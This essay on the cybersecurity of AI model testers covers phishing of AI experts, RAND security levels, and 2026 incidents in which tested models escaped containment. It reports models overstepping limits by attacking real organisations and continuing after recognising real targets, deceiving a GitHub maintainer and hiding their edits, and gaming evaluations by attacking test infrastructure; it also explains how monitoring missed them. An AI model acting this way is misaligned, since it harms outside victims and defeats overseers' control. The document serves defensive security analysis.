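Suppose there are five testers, each at work for three years, and state hackers have a 10% chance of breaking into each one in any given year. Suppose also that testers discover half of the break-ins, and that half of those discoveries become public. The chance that the public hears of no break-in is (1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^15, or about 68%. If the yearly chance of a break-in were 1%, the chance of the public hearing of none would be about 96%.

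Silence is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if testers are hard to break into as if they are fairly easy to break into. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that testers are hard to break into at about 58%. These figures are invented, and the true rates could be quite different, but silence would be even weaker evidence if testers discovered fewer than half of the break-ins.

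AISI has shown some willingness to publish bad news. It criticised its own monitoring in its account of the July 2026 incident. But the models involved had left traces on a public website and contacted members of the public, so the story might have come out anyway. A spy who quietly copied files from a server would leave nothing for outsiders to find. If AISI discovered the theft, the government might keep it secret in order to watch the intruder. A private tester would probably have to tell the developers it works for, but those developers may not want to publicise it either.

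### Deceptive emails to AI experts

In May 2024 Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, reported an email campaign against fewer than ten people. All seemed directly connected to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint didn't name. The hackers wrote from a free email account about an AI tool, showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel", and attached a zip file. Opening a shortcut inside the file displayed a harmless document while a script installed SugarGh0st, a program that records keystrokes and sends files to the hackers.

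Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Traces of language in earlier campaigns suggested that they spoke Chinese, but Proofpoint had nothing more to support that attribution and could not confidently link this campaign to a state's aims. Chinese-speaking hackers may work for a government, a company or themselves.

A later campaign has a firmer attribution. In July 2026, hackers whom Proofpoint calls TA419 wrote to AI policy experts while posing as people the experts might know or respect, including Lynne Parker, a former official in the White House science office. Proofpoint identified the hackers as a Chinese group from their malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. This is one company's judgement, and Beijing has long denied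 cyberespionage.

The first emails were harmless invitations, for example to join an advisory committee. Anyone who replied received a link to what looked like a shared Microsoft document with a login window on top. The window was a fake drawn inside the web page, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. When the victim typed a password and one-time code, the page passed them to the real Microsoft login and captured the session cookie, a small file Microsoft uses to recognize a user who has already logged in. With the cookie, the hackers could open the account without another code.

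Fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations were targeted. Proofpoint did not name them but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Reuters identified one, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university research centre. He thought the email felt slightly wrong, asked others in the field and realised that the sender was an impostor. It is not public whether any of the others gave away a password.

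There is no sign that either campaign targeted a tester, although ITPro says the 2024 targets included OpenAI employees. But the methods would suit an attack on one. In one email, the TA419 hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. AISI's staff have much more reason than the analyst to expect an email from Anthropic and to open a document sent with it. Proofpoint interpreted the campaign as a sign of interest in American policymaking as well as technology, and a government institute's draft findings would be useful for both.

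### Leaks through people with permission

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos in April 2026 both happened through access that the developers had given to outsiders. Neither was a case of state hackers breaking into a tester, and no government is known to have taken part in either.

The Mythos case better shows what could happen to a tester today, because testers usually have logins to a model rather than its weights. The outsiders avoided attention by making only mundane requests, so a developer that relies on spotting suspicious requests may miss an intruder who is willing to wait before making any.

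### Three days at AISI

The best-documented security failure at a tester involved no human attacker. AISI ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare two of its simulated networks. The models worked inside virtual machines, simulated computers that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI left internet access on so the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

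Models took 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

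The runs with unsanctioned actions began on Saturday 25 July. The following Tuesday morning, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The model was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

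Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". His description is fair for the hour after the alert but leaves out the three days before. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring noticed the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It has since promised to monitor tests as they run.

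The response is good evidence that AISI's staff take alerts seriously and can shut systems down fast, but weaker evidence that they would notice a spy. Tor traffic from a government research system is conspicuous, and a careful intruder would more likely send stolen files through an ordinary cloud service that the staff also use. If the model had not used Tor, it might have carried on for longer.

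None of the models tried to cross the barrier between the virtual machines and the rest of AISI's network, so the incident didn't test it. The machines' internet access was open by design, so no barrier could have failed there.

One detail in OpenAI (2026) would matter more to a human intruder. During a test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to try to make a server inside a government test system reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated network. A firewall that blocks incoming connections often doesn't stop a tunnel, because the computer on the inside starts the connection. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. A visitor would have reached only that one program on an isolated machine.

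Models also picked up material from the public internet and acted on it. One Mythos 5 agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a GitHub access token that another company's model had left in public view.

A hostile outsider who knew about the test could have left messages there too. If an agent had followed them, the outsider would have been directing a model with its filters off, on AISI's computers, without stealing a password. The outsider would have needed to know where the agents were looking, but the agents were revealing that themselves. There is no evidence that anyone tried this.

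### An attempt on AISI's own systems

In a separate case, a model targeted AISI's infrastructure during a hacking test that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach the systems that run AISI's tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the attempt triggered a security alert, did no damage and leaked nothing. It adds that the attempt could have succeeded if AISI had not built the infrastructure securely.

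This is the most direct public evidence of how well a tester's defences hold up, because the code was running outside AISI's systems, as a hacker's would be. AISI noticed the attempt and blocked it. But AISI is the only source for the account, and it doesn't name the model, give a date or explain which protection worked, and outsiders can't judge how hard the model tried.

The model was also trying to solve its task, whereas a state hacking group that wanted AISI's files could spend months preparing. If one route failed, the group could email a researcher, steal a supplier's key or try again when the next software flaw became known. Withstanding one attempt from a model shows that AISI's test systems had some working defences, but not whether its staff's email was secure. Hackers got into EMA through staff email.

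AISI's systems probably face more such attempts than most offices of its size. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included attacking the machine the model was running on and probing the test software for the answer. To find these cases, AISI has another model read records of the tested model's reasoning and actions, and its staff check transcripts by hand before publishing results.

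That is useful for catching a misbehaving model but rarely helps catch a spy. An intruder who logs in to a server with a stolen password leaves no transcript, and the activity of one who uses a stolen API key from elsewhere appears only in the developer's records. Catching either requires ordinary security monitoring.

### Internet access that nobody knew about

The problem at Irregular went unnoticed for months. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests. It found six runs in which Claude had reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, or while interacting with it, and broken into real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access,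 but actually had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, the made-up target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further in. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

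Like Anthropic's models, models from Meta and OpenAI escaped and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. The two accounts don't fully agree, though Irregular may be counting only the scenario that several customers had in common.

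None of this took much skill. The models used weak passwords and other well-known security gaps, and they already had internet access. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor that preventing such access is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has reportedly cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

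Irregular says the attacks were hard to spot partly because they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also cites customers' deadlines, which are typically 48 to 72 hours. Because the tests are for hacking, the logs are full of it, and standard monitoring tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do.

This last problem matters for spies as well. A program that scans other machines and tries passwords should set off an alarm on an ordinary company's network, but on Irregular's test network it may look like routine work. An intruder who got that far could blend in better there than almost anywhere else, though not in the company's email or accounts department, where hacking isn't part of anyone's job.

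But the records already contained evidence of the incidents. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by Friday. The earliest had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, it seems mainly because neither company had searched for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic accepts that it also could have checked the internet access and read the logs more thoroughly, so the failure wasn't only Irregular's.

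The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-in either. They are not AI testers, and at least one had poor security, but their cases show how easily a clumsy attack can go unnoticed, even when the models carrying it out are not trying to be discreet on behalf of an intelligence service.

Irregular's case is limited evidence about state hackers because the traffic was going out, and a network that lets a program reach the internet doesn't necessarily let strangers in. Irregular said, while still investigating, that it had no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. No public source describes how it protects the reports and attack methods that a spy would want.

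The case does show that Irregular misunderstood its own network, which is a weakness against any attacker. Staff who believe a system is sealed off have little reason to watch its internet traffic, and they may store things on it that they would never put on a connected machine.

### How quickly did developers hear about it?

OpenAI says AISI told it about the July incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. Irregular told OpenAI about its models on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular.

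In AISI's case the delay probably did no damage, since AISI had already stopped the tests itself. But if someone had stolen a copy of the key, switching off AISI's machines wouldn't have stopped them from using it elsewhere. At the 10 million tokens a day assumed earlier for a stolen key, the thief could have used 60 million tokens in six days. AISI might well have called OpenAI within the hour, but it would first have had to recognise the incident as a theft.

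## Are testers less well defended than developers?

Small private testers are probably less well defended than developers, at least against a determined state. AISI is harder to judge, because it gets more help from government security staff than most organisations of its size could expect, but in 2026 AI models found a serious flaw in its research platform for less than £150. The three largest developers have all had breaches or leaks, so they aren't a secure baseline.

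Testers aren't known to hold the weights of closed models, so the fair comparison is how well testers and developers each protect their email, files and keys. A developer may guard its weights very closely while its staff discuss unreleased models in ordinary emails. Most of what developers publish about security is about weights.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual yardstick. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that the defences would probably keep out.

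| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

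The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here because an organisation at SL3 can keep out criminals but still be breached by an intelligence service that assigns 100 people to the task for a year. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching SL5 would probably require help from a government's national security agencies.

RAND doesn't inspect or certify companies, so a developer that cites one of its security levels is assessing its own defences. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, also runs Irregular. The company's managers therefore almost certainly know about the problem, but we can't infer from this how secure Irregular is.

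### What developers promise

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, describes more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic did not promise that the standard would stop state hackers who single out the company. The standard is close to RAND's SL3.

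One of those controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At an assumed limit of 10 megabits per second (Anthropic's real figure may be quite different), copying a one-terabyte model would take about nine days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. Copying a ten-megabyte test report would take eight seconds. The control works because weights are so large, and it would do almost nothing to protect the documents and keys that testers hold.

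Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that pass its thresholds for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google doesn't claim to have reached every level it recommends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has its own list of security controls for models above its danger thresholds. The companies revise such policies often.

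Existing outside checks don't measure how well the three companies could resist state hackers. The companies hold common business certificates, such as ISO 27001, for which auditors check that a company has a system for managing security risks and follows it. The auditors don't try to break in as a foreign intelligence service would. The best-known independent rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in December 2025, but a company's own computer security is not one of the six areas it grades.

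### What developers have lost

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, as Metz reported in The New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, who learned of it more than a year later. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

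This is the developer breach that most resembles what a tester might suffer. The hacker got staff conversations, as the hackers did at EMA, and good protection for the weights made no difference. OpenAI also lost some business customers' names and email addresses in November 2025, when someone broke into Mixpanel, which it used for web analytics.

Google was a victim of Operation Aurora, and a former employee charged with stealing its AI secrets allegedly copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account. Anthropic's main known lapse is the unauthorised use of Mythos.

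We can't turn this list into a breach rate. Developers are bigger, older and more famous than testers, so they would have more incidents to report even if their defences were better.

### Side by side

A dash means the table gives no information on that point. The organisation may still have the protection, and there may be public information about it.

| | Staff and money | Security standard | Outside checks | Help from national cyber agencies | Known breaches and leaks |
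|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | About 100 staff; £360 million, over an unstated period | British government rules plus its own measures | GovAssure; penetration tests | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre | No confirmed break-in by hackers; models attacked outsiders in July 2026 |
| **CAISI** | About $10 million in 2026 | US federal security rules | Federal audits of its parent department | CISA, as for other civilian agencies | No confirmed break-in; hackers read its parent department's email in 2023, before it existed |
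| **METR** | – | – | – | – | No confirmed break-in |
| **Apollo Research** | – | – | – | – | No confirmed break-in |
| **Irregular** | – | – | – | – | No confirmed break-in; models reached outside systems from its tests |
| **Anthropic** | Thousands of staff | ASL-3 (2025) | ISO 27001 and similar | – | Unauthorised use of Mythos, 2026 |
| **OpenAI** | Thousands of staff | Its own list of controls (2025) | ISO 27001 and similar | – | Internal messages, 2023; customer details through a supplier, 2025 |
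| **Google DeepMind** | Thousands of staff | SL2 or higher recommended, depending on the model (2025) | ISO 27001 and similar, held by Google | – | Operation Aurora; files allegedly copied by an employee |

The Indian Express's funding figures for the two institutes cover different periods. CAISI's $10 million is for one year, while AISI's £360 million (about $480 million) is government funding that isn't limited to one year. Even if that were spread over ten years, AISI would have nearly five times as much a year as CAISI. Neither figure shows how much the institutes spend on security, because the money also has to pay for researchers and computing.

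The table supports only limited conclusions. The two government institutes must follow official security rules, and the three developers have published their own security commitments. METR and Apollo Research have no government department behind them and far smaller budgets than the developers, so it is reasonable to expect their defences to be weaker. This is an inference from their size, not from evidence about how careful their staff are.

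### A £150 route through AISI's platform

The best evidence on any tester's internal defences comes from AISI. Over two weeks, its staff used AI models to attack a staging copy of its research platform that held no real data. AISI reports in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* that the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials. A spy who had tricked one researcher out of a login would start from much the same position.

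The models found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users clicking on anything. One model found it for under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The findings applied equally to the real platform, and AISI has since fixed the flaws.

This casts doubt on one of the AI Security Institute's main protections. In 2024 the institute said it divided its staff into groups with access only to what they needed, and used code names for each major AI company and each pre-release test. Such divisions limit what a thief can get from one stolen account, but only if the software enforces them. Before the fix, an intruder could probably have got around some of them.

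The staging copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. A patient human spy might make fewer such attempts. AISI doesn't report whether it checked if anyone had already exploited the flaws.

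AISI deserves credit for running the test and publishing what it found. The test cost less than £1,000 in tokens. A developer that ran the same test might well find something just as bad, and it would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

In an earlier experiment on the same platform, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed-off environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the research, all without breaking into anything. Anyone who could read its output would have a useful start on a convincing email to the operator.

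### A young team inside a vulnerable government

AISI built up its own security staff fairly late. In September 2025, almost two years after the institute opened, AISI wrote in a job advert, *Principal platform/ product security engineer*, that it was founding its security engineering team. It had already taken some security measures, including regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, but its research had been running without a dedicated team of engineers to build security into the platform.

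The advertised job also included setting up controls for the custody of model weights. This suggests that AISI wanted to be ready to protect valuable weights if it ever had them. It is not evidence that AISI holds the weights of any closed model, because AISI runs open models on its own computers too.

Recruitment remains hard. AISI's July 2026 advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, offers between £65,000 and £145,000 and doesn't require a career in security. AI companies compete for many of the same engineers and can pay several times as much. But AISI has attracted researchers who turned down far higher salaries, and some security engineers may do the same.

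The security of the wider British government is a further concern for its AI safety institute. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, reported in *Government cyber resilience* that assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government IT systems. The government also had at least 228 legacy systems and didn't know how vulnerable they were to attack. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security jobs in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

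Those 58 assessments came from GovAssure, the government's scheme for checking departments' security. AISI is also subject to the scheme, according to its *Principal GRC Engineer* (2025). The audit didn't single out AISI, and the finding about old systems hardly applies to it, because its cloud platform was mostly new in 2025. The staff shortage is more relevant, because AISI relies partly on colleagues elsewhere in government. It describes its threat detection as joint work with its parent department's security operations centre, which monitors the department's networks for signs of attack.

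In November 2026 a cyberattack forced some services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and has no role in testing AI. The Prime Minister told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Engadget went further and called it an "AI-powered hack". Neither account names an attacker, so this can't count as a known state operation. The attack shows that hackers can do serious damage to a large British department, but it is weak evidence about a small institute that has newer computers and doesn't pay benefits.

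### What testers have on their side

AISI can call on people whom a private company of 100 staff would struggle to hire. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend themselves, works with AISI on hacking tests. AISI is also part of the department that took over responsibility for government cyber security in 2025, according to DSIT (2026). The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the Cabinet Office says coordinates the response to incidents across government, has run an exercise with AISI similar to the one on AISI's own platform.

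The NCSC's help is limited because it has a whole country to advise, and advice alone doesn't fix a badly configured cloud account. Despite the expertise nearby, penetration tests missed the flaw in AISI's platform, and AISI found it only when it used AI models to test the platform.

CAISI has a comparable advantage in the United States. It is part of NIST, which writes the security standards federal bodies must follow, and CISA, the national cyber defence agency, supports civilian departments. But the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had the same advantages in 2023 when hackers read its Secretary's email because of a security failure at Microsoft.

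Staff vetting protects AISI less than it might seem to. Everyone who joins needs a criminal record check and the basic screening that applies across the civil service. The July 2026 security post required Security Check clearance, a deeper level of vetting, but AISI's adverts treat higher clearance as an exception. For most staff, they mention only a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Vetting also does little to stop an honest employee from typing a password into a fake login page.

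Testers' biggest advantage is that they have less to defend. A developer has to run a public service for millions of strangers, some of whom use stolen cards and false names, and keep the model's weights on many machines to serve them. It also has thousands of employees whom a spy could trick or recruit. A tester runs no such service and could keep its most sensitive reports on a few computers that are never connected to the internet, though this may be hard for an organisation that writes to developers every day.

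If one employee in 200 would fall for a well-made fake login page, a tester with 100 staff would have about a 39% chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.995^100). For a developer with 3,000 staff, it would be practically certain. The developer therefore has to assume that an attacker already controls somebody's account and limit what any one account can reach. A small tester can more easily operate without such limits, which leaves it more exposed when an account is compromised.

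Testers also share software. AISI publishes Inspect, its toolkit for testing AI models, for anyone to use, and METR and Apollo Research build their tests on it. According to AISI, Apollo Research dropped its own system after a three-month trial because Inspect had features, including secure environments for agents, that would have taken it months to build. A small tester thus gets better containment than it could have built with its own resources.

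The drawback is that a single flaw could affect several testers at once. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a spy might try to slip in a harmful change, as Mythos 5 tried to do to another project in July. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this with Inspect. AISI has also published a guide to its wider testing infrastructure, which other testers can copy and hackers can study. Public code attracts people who report flaws as well as people who exploit them, so it's not obvious that publishing leaves testers worse off.

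### Zero Energy and the price of an attack

Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, is a test of AI models, but it also gives some indication of how hard it is for any organisation to defend itself. AISI published the results, summarised below, in December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs.

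| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful runs** | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| **Median time** | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| **Median cost** | $168 | $429 | – |

The network had many of the protections that experts recommend. AISI split it into corporate, management and research parts with separate accounts, so that a password from one wouldn't automatically work in another. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and software watched each computer for malicious programs. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC helped review the design. To take over the research part, the models had to recover the scrambled form of its main administrator's password.

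Besides the missing safeguards and security team, AISI notes that the software lacked the latest security updates. The Windows feature that AISI had switched off protects stored passwords, and the misconfigured router let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. Future versions will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

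The simulated network was in some ways harder to attack than a real company's, because it had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old servers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

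Irregular's tests seem to suggest the opposite, since GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed there against any fully hardened target. The two results may not conflict, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and Zero Energy had known gaps. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but Irregular found that it succeeded in 52% of evasion challenges, compared with 51% for the older model. Defenders who monitor their networks may therefore still have a reasonable chance against it.

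Watching a network around the clock is difficult for a small organisation. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes five people working 37 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. That is 5% of AISI's staff, but a sixth of the staff at a 30-person tester. A small tester can pay a security company to do it, though the company may not know which activity is normal on a network where AI models practise hacking all day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run could start at six in the evening and finish before half past nine the next morning. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

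The price also makes RAND's levels look dated. A run costs $168, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumed for an amateur in 2024, and the $10,000 it assumed for a lone professional would pay for 59 runs. Those budgets were also meant to cover people and equipment, and an amateur can't normally get Astra without its safeguards. Even so, an organisation that judged itself safe from amateurs in 2024 may no longer be safe from them.

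Zero Energy also gives a better idea of what a thief could do with a tester's API key. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At the 10 million tokens a day assumed earlier, a stolen key would allow about four such attacks a month, rather than the one a day implied by the earlier assumption about how many tokens each operation would need. Access to four networks could still be very valuable to a spy.

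When hacking gets cheaper, more organisations become worth attacking. Suppose a small organisation's files are worth $5,000 to a criminal, and a skilled hacker would charge $20,000 to get them. The attack would lose money. But if a model can make an attempt for $168 and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $1,680 on average, and the attack is profitable. These figures are invented, but they show how an organisation can become a target even if its defences and files stay the same.

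Intelligence services don't need to make a profit from hacking, and their limit is usually the number of skilled hackers they can spare. A state that badly wanted AISI's files could always afford to go after them, but a small tester such as METR or Apollo Research may so far have been too low a priority. A service that can hand much of the work to an AI model can pursue more of these lower-priority targets.

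For now, the attacker needs a version of the model that will help with the attack. Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Anyone with enough computing power could then run such an attack without stealing a key, and the developer would have no account to cancel.

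## How can testers be secured without weakening their tests?

Most ways of securing a tester limit what hackers could steal from it, by giving it fewer files, shorter access or a more restricted internet connection. Each of these can also make the tests worse. Some measures weaken the tests very little, while others protect one secret by exposing another, or only change whom everyone has to trust.

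### Leaving the weights with the developer

Most testers already work through an API, so they don't hold the model's weights, but a hacker could still steal their results, documents and keys.

An ordinary API gives testers only a shallow view of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare judging a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model by its answers to doing biology without a microscope. For example, a model with a backdoor may behave normally until it reads a particular phrase. A tester who can only ask questions has to guess the phrase, while one who can measure how strongly each input word affects the output can search for words with suspiciously strong effects.

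Such tests don't require a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis on the model by sending a program to the developer's servers. The program examines the model's internal calculations, and the tester gets back the results. The developer has to build this system and decide how much detail to release. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack people with the right experience, or that those people may not have the time.

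Remote testing also exposes the tester's secret questions to the developer, because they are sent to the developer's servers. This matters for private tests such as DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that, according to FedScoop, the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. A tester who uses an API has to trust the developer not to keep the questions and train on them.

A secure enclave could reduce how much the developer and the tester need to trust each other. It is a protected area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't look into. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, the tester sends encrypted questions, and the chip decrypts both only inside the enclave. The chip can also prove which program it is running, so neither side can secretly substitute one that copies the other's material.

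Enclaves aren't yet practical for most tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, they require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip could expose both the model and the questions.

### Testing on the developer's premises

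A developer can instead have the testers work on site. They leave their phones and laptops outside, work on the company's computers, read confidential papers in a supervised room, and take away only the notes that the company has cleared. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use supervised reading rooms, escorts and staff screening.

This would prevent a theft of company documents like the one from EMA. It wouldn't protect the tester's own conclusions, which its staff still have to write up and discuss with colleagues.

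The company also gains a lot of control over the test. It chooses what visiting testers see, and if it checks their notes for secrets, it can delay or dispute an embarrassing finding. The public then has to trust the company to remove only what would help an attacker.

Tlaie and Farrell call on-site testing the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". One difficulty is staff time. If five testing teams each spent 20 working days on site, each escorted by one employee, a single model would take up 100 days of the company's staff time. Distance is another difficulty. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, and METR is nearby in Berkeley, but a new institute in Asia would have to send people abroad for weeks.

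### Sealing off the test

In an isolated test environment, the model works on computers with no route to the public internet. This keeps a misbehaving model contained and makes it harder for an outsider to copy files from the test or send the model instructions. If the tester uses the model through an API, the isolation can't be complete, because the computers still need a connection to the developer.

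Isolation makes hacking tests less realistic, since real attackers download tools and look things up. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason before the July 2026 incident. A common compromise is a proxy, an intermediate server that fetches approved software on the model's behalf. But the proxy can be a weak point. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in a proxy to escape an isolated test and reach Hugging Face, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

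Everyone also has to trust whoever configured the network. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their tests were offline when they weren't. The models couldn't be relied on to stop when this happened, either. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also suspected that it had reached real systems, but then convinced itself otherwise. Only the newest model stopped on its own.

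This kind of mistake is easy to check for. Before each test, staff can try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, and call off the test if they succeed. This check wouldn't catch an unknown flaw in a proxy, but it would probably have caught the misunderstanding at Irregular, and it doesn't weaken the test.

### Keys that expire

A developer can give a tester an access key that expires on a set date, works only from the tester's network and opens only the model under test. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, a search for dormant accounts, and hardware security keys, which are small devices that staff use to log in. These devices check the web address before responding, so they would probably have defeated the fake Microsoft login page that hackers sent to AI policy experts in July 2026.

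These measures make a stolen key much less useful and hardly interfere with the test, apart from the inconvenience of renewing keys. They don't stop an intruder who stays inside the tester's network and uses each new key as it arrives.

Limiting how much testers can ask a model weakens their tests more. Research listed on AISI's blog found that raising the cap on how much computing a model can use changes how capable it appears and how fast the technology seems to be advancing. A low cap could therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

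Twelve runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy would take nearly three months at the 10 million tokens a day assumed earlier for a stolen key. A tester doing this work therefore needs a much higher limit, which makes its key more valuable to a hacker.

### Deleting data after the test

Testers can limit what hackers could steal by deleting old test data. If a tester runs one large test a month and keeps everything for three years, a single break-in exposes 36 tests. Deleting the data after 90 days cuts that to about three.

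Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require testers to destroy data, and want testers to have policies for storing and sending transcripts. They cite a contractor that left a folder of guidance on training Anthropic's models open to the public. There is no evidence that anyone misused it, but such files are easy to forget. Developers mostly have to trust that the tester has deleted every copy, including backups and email attachments.

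Deletion can also destroy evidence of mistakes. A strict 30-day rule would have removed the records in which Anthropic found the earliest break-in from Irregular's tests. On 23 October, almost three months after its own incident, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. The analysis would have been very difficult without the transcripts.

An opinion column in SC Media suggests that every test should leave a "receipt" recording the software version, its settings, who approved them and what changed. If a tester discovers a fault in its equipment months later, it should then be able to tell which customers' tests the fault affected.

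A tester could keep these receipts and delete most transcripts, which are more useful to a spy. The receipts would show which tests had used a faulty setup, but not what the model did in those tests. For the riskiest tests, it may be better to encrypt the transcripts and store them offline. This makes them slower to search, but nobody needs to search them every day.

### What AISI changed after its incident

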